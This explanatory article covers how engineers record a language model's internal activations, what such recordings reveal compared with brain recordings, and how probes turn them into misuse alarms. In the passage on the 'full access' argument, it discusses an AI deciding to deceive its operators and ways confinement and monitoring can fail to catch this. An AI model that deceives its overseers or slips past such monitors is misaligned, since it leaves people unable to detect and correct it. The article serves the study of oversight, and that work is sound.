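# How far engineers can monitor an AI's thinking by recording its internal states

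## What is there to record inside an AI?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do the "agents" that write software or browse the web for a user. Each model is an artificial neural network, which is a very long calculation made mostly of multiplications and additions. Whoever controls the computer chips it runs on can copy any number in the calculation while it runs. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, study these copies, and some AI companies now use them to watch for misuse. Researchers have not settled how much the copies reveal about what a system believes, wants or plans.

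### How a language model runs

Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can download it. It is old for the field and far from the strongest model, but larger models have the same general design. The dimensions used here come from SemiAnalysis' specification page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*.

The program first cuts its input into tokens. A token is a word or a part of one, and Llama's vocabulary holds 128,256 of them. For each token the program looks up a list of 8,192 numbers in a table. The list then passes through 80 layers, or stages of processing, one after another. Each layer reads the list, calculates 8,192 new numbers, and adds them to the ones already there. Engineers call this running list the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic for one token at layer *k* is:

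*h*ₖ = *h*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ₖ + *m*ₖ

Here *h*ₖ₋₁ is the list from the previous layer. *a*ₖ comes from a step called attention, which uses the lists of earlier tokens, so that a pronoun's list can include information from the name it stands for. *m*ₖ comes from a feed-forward step, which uses the token's own list after *a*ₖ has been added to it.

After layer 80, the program converts the last token's list into 128,256 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, though at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text and goes through the layers again to get the next one. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds.

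The weights are the multipliers in all these calculations. Llama has about 70 billion of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes by applying its weights to a particular input, and the residual stream consists of activations. The weights are the same whether the model is writing a recipe or a phishing email, so finding out what it is doing at a given moment requires looking at the activations.

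Attention also lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the lists for the tenth token stay the same whatever comes eleventh. This allows one of the recording methods that need the least computation.

### What engineers design and what training produces

Engineers only partly design a model, because training sets its weights. Meta's engineers chose the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the length of the lists and the way the parts connect. They also collected more than 15 trillion tokens of training text and chose the training objective, which in the first and longest stage is to predict the next token. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, measures how much probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over the whole collection. Later stages adjust the weights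 again so that the model follows instructions.

Engineers don't choose the value of any single weight. If the finished model can add two numbers or keep track of which character in a story is lying, it is because some arrangement of weights made its predictions better, and no engineer wrote that arrangement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of the race to build more powerful AI, describe modern AIs as "grown, rather than crafted" in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The engineers therefore have every number in the machine but no account of what each part is for, which a blueprint would normally give them.

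### The argument from full access

People have long argued that an AI could keep no secrets because engineers can read every number inside it. An early version of this argument appears in the comments under *MIRI strategy*, a post from around 2013 on the forum LessWrong. The post asks why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous AI, had not written a pamphlet for the general public. One commenter, who claimed to be an AI researcher and doubted the institute's fears, instead discussed how to confine an untrusted AI and use it only to answer questions.

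The commenter first suggested monitoring the AI's use of resources, which wouldn't require interpreting its thoughts. Finding an answer that looks innocent but secretly does harm should take more computation than finding an ordinary good answer, so auditors could detect the excess. The commenter imagined an AI in a room with an electricity meter wired to a nuclear bomb. The bomb would go off unless the AI could prove that all the energy went into a known calculation. Another participant called this a dismal plan, because an advanced AI would invent its own ways of searching for solutions, and nobody could say beforehand how much computation those should need.

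A more basic problem is that, for today's language models, the meter could show that a model wrote a lot but reveal very little about what it wrote. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its weights to process every token, as SemiAnalysis notes. At the same point in a text, a token in a recipe and a token in a plan to deceive someone therefore require nearly the same amount of arithmetic.

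When pressed, the commenter moved from measuring the AI to inspecting it, arguing that its "entire mental space" would be "available for inspection from outside." If the AI decided to take countermeasures against its auditors, both the decision and the act would be processes in the machine that outsiders could observe. Auditors could compare records of the machine's activity with the AI's own log, and treat any region that was active but missing from the log as a warning sign. They could also take more detailed snapshots at random moments.

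Yudkowsky and Soares report hearing a modern form of this from many people in the AI industry, including a handful of company leaders. An AI would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, the argument runs, and the operators, who have full access to its "brain", would notice. In either form the reasoning comes to this:

1. Every thought the system has is a state of the machine, or a series of states.
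2. Engineers can read every state of the machine.
3. So engineers can read every thought.

The first premise is hard to fault for a program on a chip. The second is also true for anyone who has the weights and the hardware, if "read" means "copy out". But the conclusion follows only if "read" means "understand". Someone who photographs every page of a diary in an undeciphered script has a complete copy but still doesn't know what the diarist thought. The argument therefore needs another premise, that someone can work out which thought a given state amounts to. Llama's state at layer 40, partway through a sentence, is 8,192 numbers. They have no labels, because next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for labelling its numbers.

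A participant in the forum thread raised the same problem, objecting that it is very hard to tell what a neural network is doing "even if you have logs". The commenter proposed building the AI instead from structures that an auditor can follow, such as probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how quantities depend on one another. For systems whose mechanisms people write by hand, the step from copying to understanding might be short. But this answer concedes a lot, because it makes the argument depend on the choice of architecture, and the industry went on to choose neural networks.

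Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that researchers who study the insides of AIs are nowhere near the understanding the argument requires. That judgment about the field may go out of date. But even if researchers found a perfect method of interpretation, the argument would still have a logical gap, because access to an AI's internal states doesn't by itself provide a way to interpret them.

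The commenter is partly right. All of a model's computation happens inside the machine, so any plan it works out must involve its activations somewhere. If investigators have a complete recording and miss the plan, they have failed to recognise it, and better methods might find it in the same recording. That would not be possible with a brain scan that never captured the relevant cells.

### How engineers make a recording

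The usual recording tool is a hook, which *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) defines as a function attached to a layer to read or overwrite its output. Each time the layer runs, the hook copies the layer's output to another part of memory. As long as the hook only copies, it does not change the text the AI produces.

Engineers still have to decide where to put the hooks. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that records the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward step, and the residual stream in each layer as the model writes. Neuronpedia (2026), an interpretability platform, offers a tool that can read and write at 34 points. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which engineers can switch on hooks for a whole layer or for one small component inside it. Only active hooks take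 up memory and computing time.

Recording activations now slows a model only modestly. *vLLM-Lens*, from a UK government code repository, is a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. It attaches hooks on request, moves the activations off the graphics chips and compresses them without loss. In a test with a 30-billion-weight model, recording one layer for every token made the program about 20 percent slower. The developers acknowledge that their comparison with rival tools may be biased, because they ran the tests on the same computers they had tuned the software for. They also ran the plug-in on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights.

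Keeping track of where each activation came from causes more trouble than copying it. To keep the chips busy, a server mixes tokens from many unrelated requests into one pass and splits long texts into pieces. Engineers at the interpretability company Goodfire had to deal with both when they recorded activations from another trillion-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that their software had to label each activation with the text and token it came from.

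All of this requires access to the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) notes that commercial services do not expose activations to the scientists who use them. Outsiders can record the activations of an open-weight model such as Llama, but only the company that runs a closed model, or someone it gives access to, can record that model's activations.

Engineers must also decide what to keep. They can store the raw activations or just summary statistics. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), another plug-in for vLLM, can reduce a layer's activations to their mean or their norm, which is a single number for the overall size of a list. Engineers can also run a monitor on the activations, such as a probe (a small classifier trained to detect one property), and store only its score. A score takes up almost no storage, but engineers can't use it to answer new questions that come up later. Finally, they can store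 no activations and keep only the text and the weights.

### Recomputing the activations from the text

An engineer can save only the text and record the activations later by feeding it through the model again with the hooks switched on. Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so each token's activations will depend on the same earlier tokens as they did when the model wrote the text. The random sampling doesn't need repeating because the text already contains its results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used this method to study when models settle on a decision, first saving each model's written reasoning, then running the whole text through in one pass and extracting the activations at chosen points, including the one just before the first word of reasoning.

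Replaying is also faster than recording live, because a model writes one token at a time but can process the tokens of an existing text together. Goodfire used this to record 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics chips.

A replay may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model performs billions of additions for every token, and a server's software may change their order depending on how many requests it is handling at once, so the same text can produce slightly different activations at different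 times. A replay that processes many tokens together may change the order again.

Slightly different activations can lead to different words. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers used code that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. This code is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests instead of 26.

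Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, recorded activations in three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only how many texts the computer processed together moved the activations by about 1 percent. When the models generated text, a quarter of the pairs of runs had diverged by the twentieth token. In a more precise 32-bit format, the text did not diverge in any pair.

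Replaying the saved text through the model reproduces the original activations with a little noise, but running the prompt again may produce a different text, in which case the recording won't match the original run. Khatri compared probe results across pairs of runs and found that, at the twentieth generated token, 0.15 percent changed when the two texts matched, against 12.9 percent when they had diverged. Khatri advises engineers who use probes on generated text to feed that text back through the model under fixed numerical conditions, or to fix the order of addition from the start. The study tested probes on easy tasks, detecting spam and telling good film reviews from bad, and Khatri expects probes for subtler dangers to be more sensitive to noise.

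A replay also requires the exact weights that generated the text. A company that updates its model and deletes the old weights can no longer recompute the old version's internal states.

### How much space a recording takes

The size of a full recording follows from the model's dimensions. Meta's own description of Llama 3.3 70B leaves out the number of layers, so SemiAnalysis took the figure from a copy of the official configuration file. Another copy, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, agrees: 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers. In bfloat16 each number takes 2 bytes. One snapshot of the residual stream after every layer therefore comes to:

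80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token

Recording Llama's activations for a million tokens takes about 1.3 terabytes. The same tokens stored as English text, at roughly four characters each, take about 4 megabytes, so the recording is about 330,000 times larger than the text. A single conversation that fills Llama's maximum length of 131,072 tokens would produce 172 gigabytes of activations, which is more than the 140 gigabytes needed to store all of the model's weights.

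The choice of what to keep changes these figures enormously. For a million tokens of Llama 3.3 70B, before compression:

| What engineers keep | Space | What they can still find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1.3 terabytes | Anything the residual stream can answer |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 gigabytes | The same, for that layer only |
| One norm per layer | 160 megabytes | Where activity was unusually strong or weak |
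| One monitor score | 2 megabytes | What the monitor was looking for |
| The text alone | 4 megabytes, plus 140 gigabytes once for the weights | Anything, after a replay and apart from rounding |

Even the top row omits the numbers inside each layer. According to the configuration file, the feed-forward step alone produces 28,672 intermediate values per layer, and storing them would add 4.6 megabytes per token.

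Even research projects need a lot of storage to record activations. *Confidence Without Cause* estimated that complete storage for two fairly small models could reach 1.57 terabytes, and extracted the activations in stages instead. Goodfire needed about 33 terabytes, compressed, for a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, or 110,000 terabytes, to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for models with at most 27 billion weights. Storing every activation from every conversation would waste money, because a company could keep the text and recompute the activations for the few conversations that look suspicious.

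### Activity, concepts, beliefs and goals

A record of an AI's "thinking" may mean any of three things. A record of activity lists the activations that occurred, with the layer and token for each. A record of concepts identifies what those activations represent, such as the French language or a flaw in code. A record of beliefs and goals describes what the system takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about. The philosopher David Chalmers calls keeping this last kind of record over time "thought logging".

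## How does observing an artificial network differ from observing a brain?

Engineers can make a complete record of activity in any model whose weights they have, which neuroscientists can't yet do for even a mouse's brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, lists this and other differences. Olah wrote that he knew little about neuroscience but was sometimes struck by how much easier his own job was. His examples were mostly networks that recognise images, so some of his points need adjusting for language models.

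### Olah's list of advantages

Researchers call the units of an artificial network neurons, after brain cells. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a single number. The first item on Olah's list is that researchers can record every neuron in a network for as many inputs as they like, and he notes that recordings over millions of inputs are not unusual. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can present only so many inputs before the animal tires. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from mice that turned a small wheel to move a picture across a screen. The median session lasted 602 trials, and the mice did worse towards the end.

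Olah also mentions the absence of recording noise. A hook copies the exact number the computer calculated, and the rounding differences Khatri measured come from the model's own arithmetic, not from the copying. An electrode in a brain picks up electrical pulses, or spikes, from several nearby cells, and software has to work out which spikes came from which cell. In the mouse study, this sorting produced 621,733 units. Some of them mixed several neurons, and only 75,708 passed the checks for a single, well-isolated neuron. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* explains that more probes in the same tissue cause more injury, the brain reacts by growing extra support cells, and the quality of the recording gradually declines.

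Engineers also already have an artificial network's connections and their strengths, which are the weights. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping which neurons in a brain connect to which. Olah points out that even a finished map, called a connectome, wouldn't show how strongly each connection acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

Image networks also contain many repeated units. A neuron that detects an edge in one corner of a picture has copies with the same weights for the other positions, so a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. By Olah's count, this leaves about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early stages of InceptionV1, a well-known image network, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. The number in InceptionV1 is small enough that he suggested studying every one. Language models also reuse the same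 weights for every token, but they still have many distinct units. Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 in the feed-forward step of each of its 80 layers, or about 2.3 million in those steps alone. Many units in such models also respond to several unrelated things, partly because of superposition, which means that the models store more features than they have dimensions.

To find out what an image neuron responds to, researchers can start with random noise and have a program adjust the picture little by little until the neuron responds strongly. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs, a complete dog's head in the resulting picture means it detects dogs' heads, while an eye alone means it probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to predict a brain cell's responses and then optimising pictures for that network. Olah doubts that this establishes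 causes equally well, because the picture may contain things that affect the network's prediction but don't matter to the real cell. The method is also harder to use on language models, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly more like another word.

Researchers can easily intervene in an artificial network. Olah cites studies in which researchers switched off neurons to remove trees and windows from generated pictures, or blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Another group rewrote a large part of a network by hand and inserted it into the original. Neuroscientists can switch some cells on and off with light (optogenetics), but they can't edit individual connections this freely. Lindsay (2022) judges in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers can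 do far more experiments on artificial networks than on even the simplest animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*.

Finally, every researcher can study an identical copy of an artificial network, but only if its weights are open. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone can look it up and check. No two mice share a neuron, and scientists soon lose access to the neurons they have studied because animals die and neurons change over time. The twelve laboratories behind the mouse map had to target one common location in every animal to check that their results agreed.

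Olah adds that he is glad he does not have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment, though he thinks people should ask whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern too.

### How much of a brain can scientists record?

The human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. Most detailed recording therefore happens in smaller animals. The recordings with the finest time resolution come from Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording channels. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, tested a version with four times as many channels as the standard probe and put two in each mouse.

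Microscopes can cover more cells. Light beads microscopy detects the calcium that enters neurons when they are active, and *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that it can record up to a million neurons. But the method takes only about two readings a second, while neurons operate on a scale of milliseconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can cover a whole human brain without surgery, though it can't distinguish individual cells.

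Wiring maps record the connections between neurons, but usually not their activity. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an entire adult fruit-fly brain, with about 50 million connections. The MICrONS project mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, after recording activity from about 75,000 neurons in that region while the mouse was alive.

The shares below assume that a mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

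| Method | What scientists captured | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Two new probes in one mouse (Chang and colleagues) | Spikes from about 1,140 neurons at once | 0.002 percent |
| Probes in 139 mice, pooled (Meshulam and colleagues) | Spikes from 75,708 well-isolated neurons, never all at once | Equal to 0.1 percent of one brain |
| Light beads microscopy | Calcium signals from up to 1 million neurons, twice a second | 1.4 percent of a mouse brain |
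| fMRI | Average activity of small regions | All of it, with no single cells |
| FlyWire | Wiring of about 139,000 neurons, without activity | All of a fruit fly's brain |
| MICrONS | Wiring of more than 200,000 cells, with activity for some | 0.2 percent of a mouse brain |

Scientists come closest to recording all of a brain's activity in very small animals. Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues recorded across the whole brain of an adult vertebrate at single-cell resolution (*Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, 2023). The size and opacity of vertebrate brains had previously prevented this.

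These methods also miss some kinds of brain activity. Quanta Magazine describes neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through whole regions and change how neurons behave for seconds or minutes. An electrode that counts spikes doesn't measure these chemicals. A full recording of a language model doesn't miss anything comparable.

### The microprocessor study

Brain recordings may eventually be as complete as recordings of artificial networks. *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes theoretical work suggesting that arrays of advanced probes could someday record from most of the neurons in the cortex. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data would be enough to explain how a system works. They recorded everything in a microprocessor, which engineers already understand, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to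 see whether those methods would produce the known explanation.

In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the joke, in which the biologist gets a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each, and waits to see whether any of them make a peculiar buzzing noise.

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how all 3,510 of the main transistors, which are electrical switches, connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip exactly and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders*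 and *Pitfall*, and treated the three games as three behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the data cover only the games starting up.

Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It may then take numbers from small stores called registers, add them in an arithmetic unit and save the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any analysis would lead towards this description.

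Researchers analyzed a microprocessor's wiring with a program that sorts neurons into types by their connections. The program found several types of transistor, and some of the groups matched real functions, such as holding a digital state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording then damaged the transistors one at a time to study the effects, as neuroscientists do with brain injuries. Forcing a transistor permanently on stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200 cases and only one game in 186. A neuroscientist might conclude that some of those 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors. They call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need during start-up and the others didn't.

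Recording individual transistors led to a similar mistake. Some of them switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, just as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five they plotted was directly involved in setting the brightness. They guessed that the transistors were responding to different stages of the game.

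When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over small areas of the chip, they saw rhythms much like brain waves. These rhythms were a by-product of the computation, though scientists might take similar rhythms in a brain as a clue to how regions communicate. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. It correctly showed that the registers affect a part called the accumulator, but in the game *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

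The last analysis reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns, and the researchers compared each pattern with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method did find real variables, but identifying them explains little about how the chip computes.

### Why the complete data were not enough

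Jonas and Kording blame the methods and the experiments, not the chip. Each game used many functions at once, so damaging a transistor couldn't show which function it served. They suggest that controlling the exact code the processor ran would have made the results far more meaningful. A theory would also have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Jonas and Kording also wanted methods that search for hierarchies, since the standard ones treated all the transistors as a flat collection.

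Many neuroscientists will object that a brain isn't a microprocessor, and Jonas and Kording accept much of this. A brain has hundreds of types of neuron, works in parallel, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. A neuron also typically has far more inputs than a transistor. Methods suited to brains might therefore fail on a chip for reasons that don't apply to brains. They answer that the chip should have been easier to study in most respects, since it is small, has no randomness and has one kind of part. But this doesn't fully meet the objection, because a method that averages over many similar neurons may work well in a brain, where many cells share a job, and badly on a chip, where one transistor may do a job alone.

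Lindsay prefers artificial networks as a test for this reason. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and training sets their connections, so the tools are less likely to fail because of an irrelevant difference from the brain. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network beforehand, because researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it. She also credits artificial networks with exposing neuroscientists' long-standing mistake of treating neurons that respond strongly to one thing as especially important. In several studies of artificial networks, such neurons mattered much less than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

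*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up the chip challenge on a real nervous system by reconstructing the circuit that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. The author worked out the circuit's effective structure from its anatomy, then searched for connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a loop of neurons whose point of highest activity moves around like a compass needle. The reconstruction succeeded, but it involved fewer than a hundred neurons and began with a good idea of what the circuit was for, which is the kind of theory that Jonas and Kording found missing.

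The chip study is a warning for AI monitoring because engineers use close relatives of the same methods on language models. They switch units off, look for units that respond to a topic, and reduce thousands of activations to a few patterns. These methods can give results just as misleading as the *Donkey Kong* transistors. But engineers can also choose every input and change any activation, so they can run the controlled experiments that Jonas and Kording didn't run. However, unlike Jonas and Kording, they have no blueprint to check their results against.

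### In what ways is a brain easier to read?

Brains have landmarks, such as the substantia nigra, a small area deep in the brain that does much the same job in the same place in different people and even in different species. Meshulam and colleagues could assign each neuron in their data to a named region on a standard atlas of the mouse brain, and so combine results from 139 animals. A trained network has numbered layers, but training may put a given function in any of them, spread it over several or duplicate it. A second training run from a different random start may put it somewhere else. An atlas of one model is therefore of limited use for the next, and companies replace their models often.

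Evolution and biology also limit how a brain can arrange its work. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, points out that computations that run long or spread widely across the brain use more energy, which favors keeping them compact. Long-distance connections in the brain mostly form before birth, and later learning changes them only locally. Someone who wanted to hide their fear from electrodes in their head might learn to feel less of it, but probably couldn't move it to another part of the brain. It is less clear how strong this argument is, because an artificial network's layout is fixed too, and changing only the strengths of its connections is enough to give it very different abilities.

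After long study, neuroscientists also know a great deal about what mice and people can see, remember and learn, so they can match a recording to a behaviour they understand. In the wheel task, for instance, Meshulam and colleagues knew when the picture appeared, when the mouse moved and when it received water. Researchers can build equally controlled tests for a language model, but they have had only a few years to learn how these models behave. A model may also do well on one task and badly on another that a person would consider similar.

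Functions are less neatly divided among brain regions than an atlas suggests. In the mouse map, activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain, while responses to the picture were confined to fewer regions. Meshulam and colleagues note earlier studies in which scientists silenced a region that seemed to be involved in a decision and saw little change in behaviour. Jonas and Kording suspect that the apparent division of the brain into modules "may well be an illusion". Even so, a rough map gives researchers a place to start, and nobody has an equivalent map that works across language models.

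### Are the rules of learning easier to understand than the result?

Identifying some parts of a network may not be enough to understand it if its knowledge is too complicated to summarise. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this knowledge is too complicated. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn to understand every line. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They conclude that people understand the rules of learning far better than the trained networks those rules produce.

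Their main argument is about compression, meaning how short a complete description could be. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play without losing. The board game Go has no known short set of rules for strong play. A network that plays Go well must contain the game's complexity somewhere, and a short summary of the network would leave out much of what makes it good. The everyday world is more complicated still. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, facts that no one could work out from a general principle. In 2019 researchers could not readily shrink a standard image-recognition network below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

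Some scientists hope for a middle level of description, like temperature and pressure in a gas, which summarise the motion of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison fails because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose traces of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry effects of old experiences. They advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns, since genes and learning rules should be shorter to describe than everything a person has learned.

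This advice doesn't transfer well to monitoring. Two models trained with identical code on different data can end up with different knowledge and habits, so an engineer can't learn from the code what one of them is doing during a particular conversation. The argument about compression is also weaker for monitoring than for a complete theory, because an engineer who wants to know whether a model is lying doesn't need a short account of everything it knows. That one answer may be easy to extract even if nobody can summarise the whole system. Lindsay sees no guarantee of a satisfying explanation for every network, but thinks it reasonable to expect a description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations.

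Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand such networks. They also say that brains could be easier to understand than these networks if brains have stronger modules, simpler relationships between their parts, or more noise, but they give no evidence that brains have these advantages overall. They have no doubt that an image network is far easier to understand than a human brain.

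### What access contributes to understanding

Olah returned to the comparison in 2026, in a video keynote to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so this account relies on an attendee's notes, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the notes, Olah said that language models are easier to study than brains, so if scientists can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. He also asked the audience to help understand what AI companies are building, and said there were "two to three years" in which to influence AI's effect on the world.

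The attendee agreed with the technical comparison but thought that Olah had misjudged the audience. In the attendee's view, many scientists who mainly want to understand intelligence have already left for AI, and those who remain are often more interested in animals. When someone asked a hostile question, other people applauded. The notes are one person's impression, but Olah did ask neuroscientists for help, five years after he listed the reasons why his job was easier than theirs.

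Most of the items on his 2021 list concern access to the network. Engineers can record every unit without instrument noise, read the connection strengths, change whatever they like and share an exact copy. Neuroscientists can do none of these things with a mammal's brain, and better instruments would help them. Repeated units and optimised pictures contribute to understanding, but they work best in image networks. The brain's advantages, its stable regions and the long study of behaviour, also concern understanding. As Lindsay puts it, "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck", and better recording tools won't supply these advantages for a language model.

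Easy access can still improve understanding if researchers use it to test their explanations. Lindsay proposes grading methods of analysis on a scale. The lowest methods produce nothing interpretable, the next give a vague intuition, the next give a definite prediction, and the highest give predictions that come true in a new experiment. She gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits in blurred or speckled images. Suppose an analysis finds one pattern of activity for the digit and another for the speckles. A researcher can delete the speckle pattern while the network runs. If the explanation is right, the network should then read the digits better, and if it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, however appealing. An engineer with the network's weights can run this test in an afternoon, whereas neuroscientists can rarely do anything so precise in an animal.

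## How can a recording of activations raise an alarm?

Engineers can turn a recording into an alarm by training a probe to detect one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Google uses probes to watch for misuse of its Gemini models, and Anthropic has tested them on real conversations with Claude.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of activations. To build one, an engineer collects texts with and without the property of interest and labels them 1 and 0 respectively. The engineer then runs every text through the model and records the activations at one layer. For now, suppose that each text yields a single list of activations, *h*.

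A training program then looks for a list of weights, *w*, with one weight for each activation, and one further number, the offset *b*. These weights belong to the probe, and the model's own weights stay as they were. The probe's score for a text is:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. Since *z* can be any number, the probe converts it into a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

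*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

A *z* of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, and larger scores bring *p* closer to 1. The training program adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the texts labelled 1 and low for the others. It measures error as −log *p* for a text labelled 1 and −log(1 − *p*) for a text labelled 0, averaged over all the texts, so a confident mistake adds much more to the error than an uncertain one.

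Suppose a toy model has only three activations per layer. Training has produced *w* = (1, 2, 0.5) and *b* = −0.6, and a new text gives *h* = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5). Then:

*z* = (1 × 0.8) + (2 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 1.5) − 0.6 = 0.55

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.55) ≈ 0.63

The probe gives a probability of about 63 percent that the text has the property. Whether this raises an alarm depends on the threshold the engineer chooses. A threshold of 50 percent would flag the text, but a threshold of 90 percent would not. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the training set. If half the training texts had the property but only a tiny share of real texts do, the true probability is much lower.

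Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text's activations lie along it. A linear probe therefore works well only if the model represents the property roughly as a direction. Engineers can instead use a small neural network as the probe. It can detect more complicated patterns but has more numbers to fit.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

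A model produces a list of activations for every token, so a probe produces a score for every token. Engineers then need to combine these scores into one for the whole text, a step they call pooling. The obvious ways are to take the mean, the highest score, or the score of the last token.

Each rule has a weakness. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten consecutive tokens in a text of 1,000, and those ten score +6 while the rest score −2. The mean is −1.92, so the text looks harmless. The maximum is 6, which would raise an alarm, but so would a harmless text in which one odd token scored +6. A compromise is to average the scores over a moving window of ten tokens and take the highest average. The harmful text then scores 6, while the harmless one scores at most −1.2, because nine ordinary tokens outweigh the odd one.

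An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two lists of weights, *q* and *v*. For each token *j*, *v* · *h*ⱼ is the score and *q* · *h*ⱼ determines how much that score matters:

*z* = Σⱼ exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ)(*v* · *h*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *h*ⱼ)

This is still an average over all the tokens, but a lopsided one, in which a few tokens can carry most of the weight.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

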